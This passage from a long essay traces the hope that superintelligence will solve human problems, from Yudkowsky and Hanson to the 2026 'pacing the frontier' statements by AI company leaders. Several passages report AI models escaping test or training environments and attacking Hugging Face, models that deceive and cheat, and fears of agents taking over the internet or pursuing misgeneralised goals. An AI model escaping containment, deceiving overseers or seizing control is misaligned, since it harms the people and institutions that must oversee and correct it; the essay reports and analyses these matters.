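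Hanson asked how this differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is *efficient* optimisation across many domains. A billionaire with a thousand engineers may hit the same small target as one brilliant engineer, but uses far more resources. Another reader complained that the formula leaves out the number of attempts, so natural selection gets as many bits for an eye that took millions of years to evolve as an engineer would for designing an equally good one in an afternoon.

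The measure also depends on knowing what the agent wants. Any sequence of thirty coin tosses would count as 30 bits of optimisation by a mind that wanted exactly that sequence, but there is no reason to suppose such a mind exists. Yudkowsky's test was whether naming a goal gives a shorter description of events than leaving it out. He also wrote that highly optimised outcomes are strong evidence of an optimiser. A reader pointed out that this follows only if an optimiser would be likely to produce such outcomes. If every optimiser could manage at least 100 bits, a result of only 10 bits would be evidence that none was involved.

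This way of thinking makes premise 2, that human problems are fundamentally a matter of finding the right answer or action, look stronger than it is. Once someone has ranked the possible outcomes, ending tyranny and curing cancer become the same kind of task, a search for an outcome near the top of the ranking. But people rank outcomes differently, as when two peoples claim the same land, and no amount of optimisation power can determine whose ranking to use. Yudkowsky proposed an answer in 2004, "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a machine would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

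### Intelligence without goodness

The idea of optimisation also ended what remained of Yudkowsky's belief that a clever enough machine would be good. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he traced the change to a science-fiction story he was trying to write. In 2002 he had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and had thought of them as opposites because only intelligence can look ahead. His story needed something that was neither, so he invented a physical effect that made a certain event happen, along with the earlier events that led to it. The effect had no mind and no ancestors, but like intelligence and natural selection, it narrowed the future to a small range of possible outcomes.

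As long as he pictured an AI as a mind with goals, he could imagine it seeing that some goals were better than others and improving its own. He couldn't imagine this of the device in his story, which just made things happen. He now saw an AI as a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function, a rule that scores those outcomes. Depending on the rule, the same machinery would "steer the future anywhere".

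Yudkowsky later concluded that an AI goal system he had designed in 1997 would definitely have wiped out humanity. So far as the design made sense at all, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. In 2001 he had recommended Friendly AI as something to do just to be sure. After his awakening he thought it was essential, and his promise to end the evils of the world now depended entirely on someone giving the machine the right goals.

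Roko, a regular commenter, objected that human minds are not utility maximisers, so other minds needn't be either. He knew of no evidence that minds which rewrite themselves tend to become maximisers, and he thought it dangerous to build one just because the mathematics was simple. His example of something that maximises nothing was a program that alternates between outputting A and B forever. Another reader replied that the program perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to alternation and 0 to everything else. Roko rightly answered that every agent is trivially a maximiser by this standard. The standard is therefore useless for predicting what a machine will do.

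Yudkowsky agreed that people are not maximisers but kept his main point, which doesn't depend on their being so. A machine can be very capable and care nothing for people without maximising anything perfectly. Roko's objection is stronger against confident predictions of disaster, because if minds come in many kinds, some capable ones may have mixed and moderate motives, as people do. Yudkowsky still thought a good outcome possible. In the months after the essay, he wrote a series called Fun Theory about what would make life worth living once a friendly superintelligence had removed the usual troubles.

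### Could one system outrun the world?

If a superintelligence keeps whatever goals it starts with, it matters a great deal whether there will be one superintelligence or many. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and Yudkowsky's institute later collected their posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities as it improves itself.

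Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors for millions. It plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade anyone that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up.

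Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up in a large community of makers and users. He thought that at most three bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The early lead of our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry were much less one-sided, mainly, he thought, because information leaked to rivals. He expected leaks to matter even more in future.

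Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had left the most important part of the process unchanged, the brains of the people designing them. If tools speed up only a tenth of a team's work, even infinitely fast tools will shorten the job by no more than a tenth. An AI that rewrites its own way of thinking speeds up all of the work, including the next rewrite. His precedent was the human brain, which is built much like a chimpanzee's yet gave humans control of the planet. Hanson couldn't see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. He thought a mind's ability came largely from the many particular things it knows, which redesigning the mind can't supply.

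They debated the matter live in 2011 without settling it. Two years later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast it as a question about returns on investment, asking how much a mind improves when it uses its thinking to get better at thinking. This is the same unknown as *r*, the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky listed several such questions as open, and proposed that each side draw its curve and say which historical facts would count against the other curves. This was more cautious than his 1996 calculation, in which the doublings simply came faster and faster.

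In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the debate's standing among transhumanists to that of the Scopes Trial. He thought Hanson's side was outdated in one respect, because Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be scanned and simulated human brains, and machine learning has progressed much faster than brain scanning. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took over the case for gradual change in 2018. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, so people would live with powerful but imperfect AI for some time before superintelligence arrived.

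Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that AI became general much earlier, and with much less self-improvement, than he had argued it would when debating Hanson. Several competing companies have released useful but flawed systems for years, which fits the gradual view better. But this doesn't show what will happen once machines do all the work of AI research, the case Yudkowsky cared about most.

Each answer presents a problem for the hope. A single system that became far more capable than the rest of the world could end war or poverty everywhere, but its makers would have to get its goals right the first time. If many systems advance together, one mistake is less likely to be fatal, but they may compete with each other much as companies and countries do now.

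### Moloch and the Gardener

Competition of that kind is the main subject of *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), which became one of the community's best-known essays. Alexander took the title from a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for modern civilisation. He wanted to know why a system continues when everyone in it hates it.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so with a thousand farms nobody makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, they all earn $700. If one owner, Steve, switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. Every owner has the same reason to switch off the filter, and if they all do, they earn nothing again.

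Alexander found the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops, political corruption and the growth of cancers. When competition is intense, someone finds a way to get more of what everyone is competing for by sacrificing something else valuable. The others must do the same or lose, so eventually they have all made the sacrifice and their relative positions are the same as before. He also described an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses or fails to enforce the rule. Every citizen hates the rule, but none can safely be the first to break it.

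None of these evils comes from ignorance. Alexander remarked that anyone can imagine every country halving its army and spending the savings on infrastructure. Hardly anybody would object, but no country can bring this about alone. He listed four things that keep such competitions from ruining everything: spare resources, physical limits, firms' and politicians' need to please people, and coordination through governments and customs. He expected advancing technology to weaken the first three, and doubted that people could coordinate well enough to compensate. A well-run country could not save itself by staying out of the competition, because harsher rivals would outcompete it.

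He concluded that only a power over everyone would be enough, and that a superintelligence could be that power. He wrote that people should "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values".

This hope differs a lot from Yudkowsky's in 1996, when he thought that every problem would be obvious to a high enough mind. The owners of the fish farms already know the answer, and a superintelligence would help them mainly by making them all keep to it. Alexander had in effect given up premise 2 for a large class of evils. He relied instead on the second half of premise 3, that enough intelligence can obtain whatever else a solution needs, which here is obedience. He also needed premise 4 more than Yudkowsky had, since nobody could remove a Gardener with bad values. Goedecke, a critical reader of the essay, observes that a ruler strong enough for the job would have to be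 God.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that the essay is too pessimistic because it seems to assume that people are 100 percent selfish, and that niceness would have a chance if they were 95 percent selfish. In the lake example, that much kindness would not be enough by itself. Steve gains $299 by switching off his filter and costs the other owners a total of $999, so he would leave it on only if he valued each dollar of theirs at about 30 cents or more. But even perfectly selfish owners would vote for an inspector and a large fine, because each would then earn $700 instead of nothing. Alexander knew that governments solve such problems within a country, but his case for a Gardener depends on governments being unable to solve them between countries. They sometimes have, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

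The Gardener would also be less useful when people want different things. Everyone on the lake would rather have clean water, so forcing them to clean it would give them all what they wanted. But in a dispute over land, the Gardener would have to take a side.

### Did the training work?

Most LessWrong readers were never going to build a superintelligence, but many hoped that better reasoning would improve their own lives and let them do more good. The community is therefore a small test of how much better thinking can achieve.

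Alexander doubted it almost from the start. In *Extreme Rationality*, posted in April 2009, he distinguished the ordinary good sense of an educated person from what people gain by formally studying bias and probability. The study had given him a good deal of mental clarity, but he couldn't name a practical benefit except from some side subjects. When another member invited readers to list theirs, only a handful replied. Alexander guessed that the correlation between this kind of training and success in life was about 0.1, which would account for about 1 percent of the variation in people's success.

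He suggested several reasons. Willpower might be the limiting factor, in which case better reasoning would add little without more of it. People already think carefully about matters that affect them directly, such as business, and many skills don't consist of explicit reasoning at all. A champion pool player would not improve by doing calculus before each shot. Alexander also tracked his decisions for a few days and found that he almost never used the techniques, and often ignored the result when he did. One reader answered with examples of serious mistakes that training ought to prevent, such as spending years preparing for a job without checking what it pays or how likely you are to get it.

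Members founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012 to teach these skills in workshops. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* covered people who attended its four-day workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. CFAR surveyed 196 participants shortly beforehand, and 135 of them (69 percent) answered again about a year later. The table shows some of the changes, measured in standard deviations. A change of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

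| Measure | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Finding emotions a help rather than a hindrance | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Solving a logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

The puzzle was one of the few direct tests of reasoning. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Half the participants got each reasoning question before the workshop and the other half got it afterwards, so the samples were small. On this puzzle, 34 percent answered correctly before the workshop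 and 43 percent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On three other tests of bias, the study didn't detect the bias in the participants, so it couldn't show whether the workshop reduced it.

The two largest gains are also the least reliable. Keys noted that the workshops teach people to value planning for obstacles and using their emotions, so participants may have learned which answers sound good. The study had no control group, and people who sign up when their lives feel stuck may improve anyway. Keys gave some reasons to think the gains were not due only to the passage of time. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 a year at that age, far less than 0.24. If the 61 people who didn't answer the second survey had not changed at all, the gains would shrink by about a third, so a gain of 0.45 would become 0.31.

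Participants probably felt and worked somewhat better a year later, and the workshops may well have been part of the reason. But the study found little evidence of better reasoning, which is awkward for a programme meant to teach it. The workshops trained habits rather than raising intelligence, so the result is little direct evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Still, Alexander's point about willpower also applies to premise 3, because extra thinking achieves little when something else is in short supply.

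### The institute turns to warning

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and for several years worked mainly on the mathematics of how a trustworthy superintelligence might reason. At the end of 2020 it announced that its main research programme had fallen short of its hopes. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now wanted governments to agree internationally to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the subject far better.

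In a 2023 article in *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky had already called for a worldwide halt and written that governments should be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers train modern AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what such a system will end up wanting. A system trained to behave well may want something that merely coincided with good behaviour during training. They expect the system to pursue that instead once it is much more capable than people, and they think humanity would get no second try.

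The book keeps premise 1 and a very strong form of premise 3. Its superintelligence starts with little more than its intelligence and uses it to obtain money, helpers, laboratories and weapons. Yudkowsky once expected a friendly superintelligence to cure disease in the same way. Like other versions of the fear, the book's argument doesn't need premise 2. On premise 4, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that nobody can safely direct a superintelligence with present methods. They have not ruled out a good superintelligence, so they keep the hope, but for a later and wiser generation. In April 2026 Yudkowsky was still arguing that only law could prevent extinction.

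Many in the community think Yudkowsky is too certain that AI will destroy humanity. Hanson never accepted that one system would pull far ahead of the rest of the world, and Christiano expects more warning and more chances to correct mistakes than Yudkowsky does. In March 2023 Alexander put the risk that AI would destroy humanity at about one in three, and gave Yudkowsky's estimate as more than nine in ten. People whose estimates are lower than Yudkowsky's have more reason to keep building AI, and some members of the community went to work for the companies developing the systems he wants to stop.

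## How did the companies that build AI come to speak this way?

In 2006 the Singularity Institute began holding an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, funded it, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and video game designer, met Thiel there and persuaded him to back a new company, DeepMind.

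Hassabis had prepared for a year. Business Insider, drawing on the New York Times, reports that he got Thiel's attention by talking about chess and how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces are worth the same. Thiel met him and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, invested later. In a reply to the online post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said he had missed the first funding round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

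OpenAI's links to the institute are looser. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both recommended Bostrom's book on superintelligence before they co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and Thiel was among the backers OpenAI named at its launch. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million.

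Singularity enthusiasts supplied introductions, some early money and reasons to think the project was possible. Most of the later money came from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other large investors, who had ordinary commercial reasons to pay for AI. Thiel has since turned against Yudkowsky. Gizmodo reported that in a September 2025 lecture, Thiel described a modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave Yudkowsky as an example.

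### DeepMind's two steps

DeepMind's business plan in 2010 was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In an interview with Stanford University's president, Hassabis recalled that the plan confused the few venture capitalists he could find in Britain (McDowell, 2026). He meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and then using it to answer "the big questions in science, all of them", including the nature of time and of reality. He also had medicine in mind.

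Hassabis was claiming something closer to the middle version of the hope, that AI will solve most technical problems, although his slogan sounds like the strongest version. He now applies "everything else" more widely, to productivity and much more, but he still leaves some of the hardest questions to people. If machines end scarcity, he expects that economists will have to devise a new kind of economic system and philosophers will have to work out what gives life meaning.

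Hassabis's tests for choosing problems are narrower still. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) lists three things that make a problem suitable for today's AI: a vast number of possible answers, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence has all three, but a dispute over land lacks a clear objective. DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted protein shapes well enough to win Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize.

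In June, Hassabis said that the plan's broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well" and that he expected AGI in about 2030. He was much less happy about the conditions in which companies were building it. He would have liked researchers to develop general AI slowly in a shared institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it arrived ten years later, while using specialised systems like AlphaFold to cure diseases. Chatbots ended that possibility by turning general AI into a valuable product. Now a company that takes longer to make a system safe falls behind one that doesn't, much as a fish farmer in Alexander's essay loses money by running a filter.

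### What the leaders promised

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. Altman published *The Intelligence Age* on his blog in September 2024. A month later Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on what AI could do if all went well. The table compares these with Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, a forecast by Hassabis reported in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the opening of Amodei's later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

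| Statement | Problems named | Timescale | Conditions | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, October 2023 | Every "material problem" | None given | Nobody slows the work down | All technical problems |
| Altman, September 2024 | Climate, space settlement, "all of physics" | Superintelligence perhaps in "a few thousand days", triumphs "eventually" | Enough chips and energy; people manage the risks | Most technical problems |
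| Amodei, October 2024 | Disease, mental illness, poverty, bad government, loss of meaning | 5–10 years after powerful AI arrives | People avoid the main dangers and work for a fair outcome | Most technical problems, and help with the rest |
| Altman, June 2025 | Almost anything | The 2030s | Alignment, wide access, good governance | Close to everything solvable |
| Hassabis, February 2026 | Disease, energy, travel to the stars | 10–15 years | A disruptive transition | Most technical problems |
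| Amodei, September 2026 | Most major diseases, slow growth, lack of freedom | 5–10 years for disease | More careful, slower development | Most technical problems, and help with the rest |

Altman's claims broadened between his two essays. In 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, he expected "massive prosperity" and listed a few triumphs, all scientific or technical. PC Gamer quoted his warning that it would "not be an entirely positive story". Three thousand days after that essay would be late 2032. In 2025 he claimed that intelligence, energy and good governance could bring anything else, which is close to the strongest version of the hope.

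TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s* notes that Altman's 2025 essay also used social media feeds as an example of failed alignment, because they are very good at keeping people scrolling but leave them wishing they had stopped. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger from the rationalist community who writes about AI, thought the essay far too soothing. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he accused Altman of trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when the default was that it would not be.

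Amodei gave the most detailed forecast in 2024. He expected AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and explained why factors such as the speed of experiments would prevent it from going faster. He claimed much less about politics, where he saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy or peace unless people pushed it in that direction. In September 2026 he wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", which puts the cures between 2031 and 2036. In 2024 he had also given 5 to 10 years, but counted them from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought might come as early as 2026.

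Andreessen made the boldest claim about technology, with the fewest conditions. He called AI a "universal problem solver" and argued that because it would save lives, any slowdown would cause deaths. He called such preventable deaths "a form of murder". Yudkowsky had used a similar argument for speed in 2000. The argument includes deaths from AI arriving late but leaves out deaths from it arriving too early, so it settles the question only for someone who already thinks early AI would kill almost nobody.

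Andreessen also named the pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, among the "patron saints" of his cause. The e/acc movement began on Twitter in 2022. Its name is a play on effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible, many of whose members worry about AI. The best-known founder of e/acc, who posted as Beff Jezos, is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. He and his allies start from a theory in physics that matter with energy flowing through it tends to form structures that are good at capturing that energy and giving it off as heat. They see life, markets and intelligence as increasingly effective structures of this kind. They conclude that civilisation should follow this tendency by using more energy and creating more intelligence, and that free competition will achieve this better than any central plan.

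Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a tumour is also good at capturing energy and that is no reason to help it grow. The founding text of e/acc also disclaims any special loyalty to biological life, so the movement fits none of the three versions of the hope. It may promise much more intelligence, but solving human problems would be a side effect. Accelerationists trust competition to decide what should survive, which is the opposite of the view in Alexander's essay on Moloch.

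### The calls to slow down

Amodei's tone changed first. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than for its warnings. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was comparing governments to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In four years AI models had gone from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at the large AI companies, while politics moved more slowly.

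In July well over a thousand employees of competing companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about machines that do AI research. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They said that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", but they saw a real risk that it would improve faster than people could understand or control it, and said that competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of AI development. One OpenAI signatory, Leo Gao, wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

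Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said they wanted to be able to slow down later but didn't want a pause. Their statement, which did not ask anyone to slow down yet, came soon after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

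That attack was one of two reasons Amodei gave in September for slowing down immediately. He feared that a more capable group of AI agents that behaved as badly might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to study. Learning about dangerous AI from the models of that time would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models sometimes deceive and cheat, so he thought even an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

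In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent machines from taking over AI research completely, and wider control of the pace of progress. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from it, and he believed that people could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he lost that last belief.

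In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the last day of November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, went further in one respect by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman reasoned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This was a change from Altman's 2025 plan, which was to solve alignment first and then make access widely available.

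To measure capability, they suggested perplexity, an idea that Pachocki had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

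A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. The score can rank models against one another, but it is a poor guide to how far they exceed people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models beat people at guessing the next word, though those models were much worse than people at almost everything else.

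The proposal has larger gaps. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since Altman and Brockman said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But a limit that the companies can loosen and nobody enforces would restrain only companies that already wanted to be careful.

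### Have they given up the hope?

None of these people said that AI would do less than they had promised. Amodei opened both of his essays on pacing with the cures he expects, and Altman and Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They changed their minds about premise 4, that everything else follows once people have safely directed the machine, and now think that directing it safely will take more time than competition allows.

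Someone who fully believes in the hope can still want to delay superintelligence. If superintelligence would end all death, each year of delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.7 percent of the people now alive. But the year would still save more of those people than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. For anyone who put that chance at one in three, as Alexander did in 2023, the year would need to remove only about a fiftieth of the danger. The time would have to be used well, because a delay that didn't reduce the danger would only lead to more deaths. Fewer people would die during the delay if specialised systems could cure diseases in the meantime, as Hassabis wanted.

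Amodei has therefore postponed the hope, though not by much. Altman and Brockman have put a condition on it. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future. Yudkowsky, by contrast, put the singularity ahead of humanity in 1998. If people could never safely loosen the limits, problems that only a vastly superhuman mind could solve would remain unsolved, and the strongest version of the hope would fail. The milder versions would survive, because an AI somewhat more capable than people could still cure many diseases.

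### Conviction or commercial interest?

People who run AI companies have obvious reasons to exaggerate what AI can do. OpenAI was raising billions of dollars when Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that the way forward was "paved with compute, energy, and human will". PC Gamer suggested that he had left out an obscene amount of cash. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) said many of his statements were more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future. Even *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, which was addressed to fellow believers in growth and technology, called him "hardly a disinterested observer". Hassabis told his Stanford audience that some of his rivals sounded far too certain, and that raising money might be one of their motives.

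But people held this hope before there was money in it. Good, Vinge and the young Yudkowsky had no AI products to sell. Hassabis took no salary in DeepMind's early days, when the company was running out of money and its program could not win a single point at Pong, a video game from the 1970s. DeepMind later gave away AlphaFold's predictions for 200 million proteins, though Hassabis thought keeping them would have been hugely valuable. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, years before he had a company to promote. These facts don't prove that their forecasts are right, but they would be hard to explain if these people believed nothing they said.

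The warnings of 2026 are harder to interpret. Few companies advertise a product by saying that it might escape their control, and slowing down can be expensive. OpenAI said that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei had disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He also complained that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. In Mowshowitz's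 view, Amodei has to assert this because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race to make it safer.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described the commercial background to Amodei's September essay. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, while claiming that it could compete for $30 trillion of revenue. A limit on the rate of progress suits the leading company, which stays ahead if everyone moves at the same rate, whereas a ceiling lets the other companies catch up while the leader waits. Amodei emphasised the rate of progress, and OpenAI's leaders proposed a ceiling two months later. This may be a coincidence, and both plans would also make the work safer if governments enforced them, but each company asked for the kind of restraint that would disadvantage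 it less.

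## Are all human problems the kind that computation can solve?

The recent plans to slow AI down all concern premise 4, that the machine can be directed safely. Premise 2 is that human problems are fundamentally about finding the right answer or action, and it could be false even if the machine were safe, brilliant and obedient.

A well-posed problem has a goal, a set of permitted moves and a test for success. In Sudoku, the goal is a full grid, the permitted move is to write a digit in an empty square, and the test is that no row, column or box contains the same digit twice. Even someone who can't solve the puzzle can check a solution.

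A city might need 5,000 new homes and have three places to put them: an old rail yard near the centre, the high street, where builders would replace low shops with blocks of flats, and a meadow on the edge of town. Parts of this problem are well posed. Engineers can work out how many flats the rail yard would hold and test its soil for poisons. But the residents have no common goal. Renters want lower rents, shopkeepers want customers and homeowners want quiet. Until the city chooses among these aims, nobody can say what would count as a solution.

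### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber of the University of California, Berkeley, called problems like this "wicked" in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They meant tricky rather than evil, and contrasted wicked problems with "tame" ones, such as those in chess or mathematics. Three of the ten features they listed bear directly on premise 2.

Wicked problems have no agreed formulation. One resident thinks the city has too few homes, another that investors are leaving flats empty, and a third that too many employers have crowded into one place. Each diagnosis implies its own remedy, such as building homes, taxing empty flats or moving jobs elsewhere. Collecting all the facts first doesn't settle the disagreement, because people need a diagnosis to know which facts to collect.

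There is also no final test of a plan. A sudoku ends when the grid is full and correct, but new homes keep affecting rents, traffic and schools for generations. A plan that looks like a success after five years may look like a mistake after thirty. Planners stop when they run out of time or money, or decide that a plan is good enough.

Solutions to wicked problems also can't be tested without lasting consequences. A city can't build on its meadow to see what happens and then undo it, the way a chess player can try out moves on a spare board. A superintelligence could help a good deal here by providing a simulation accurate enough to test plans in. It could also forecast the effects after thirty years, but the forecast wouldn't settle how much those effects should matter compared with the effects after five.

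The best reply to Rittel and Webber appeared in the same year, although it was not written as a response to them. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973), who had helped create the General Problem Solver, argued that no real boundary separates well-structured problems from the rest. Even chess is well structured only in principle. No player can calculate the best move in most positions, so a program maximises a rough score instead and has to reassess when its opponent makes an unexpected move. Simon thought it hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised.

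Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. The client provides a few needs and a budget. The architect divides the house into parts, and working on each part brings further requirements to mind. Thinking about the heating, for instance, raises the question of how cold the winters get. Each small task is well structured while the architect works on it, even though the whole problem never is. Simon saw no reason a program couldn't work the same way, by switching between solving the current task and searching its memory for requirements it had overlooked. AI systems now do something similar when they turn a vague request into a working program.

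So vagueness alone is no barrier to computation. But unlike the people in Simon's examples, the city's residents disagree about what would make the result valuable. The architect has one client. In Simon's other example, the design of a British battleship, some fourteen departments took part, and all of them wanted a good ship. When their requirements clashed, they met and agreed on the compromises that would least reduce the ship's value, and a board approved the result.

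Computer scientists who want to do good often overlook this difficulty. *AI for the Common Good?!* (Berendt, 2018) examined 99 contributions to conferences on AI and data science for social good, and found that researchers did not ask often enough what the problem was or who had defined it. The paper also draws on political philosophy, which distinguishes between substantive and procedural views of the common good. On a substantive view, people can list in advance what is good for everyone, such as health or shelter. On a procedural view, the common good is whatever people settle on through fair discussion. If the procedural view is right, the city's question has no right answer until the residents have discussed it. A machine might predict what they would decide, but its prediction would not have the authority of their decision.

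### Problems that defeat every computer

Some well-defined problems are beyond any computer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, stopping if the prediction is "runs forever" and running forever if the prediction is "stops". The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

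A problem is undecidable if no single method can solve every case of it. People and machines can still solve particular cases, and few human problems have this form. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computability to argue that machines could never reach superintelligence. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein might all fall within the range of ordinary computation, and that Bringsjord had given no reason to think people were near the top of that range.

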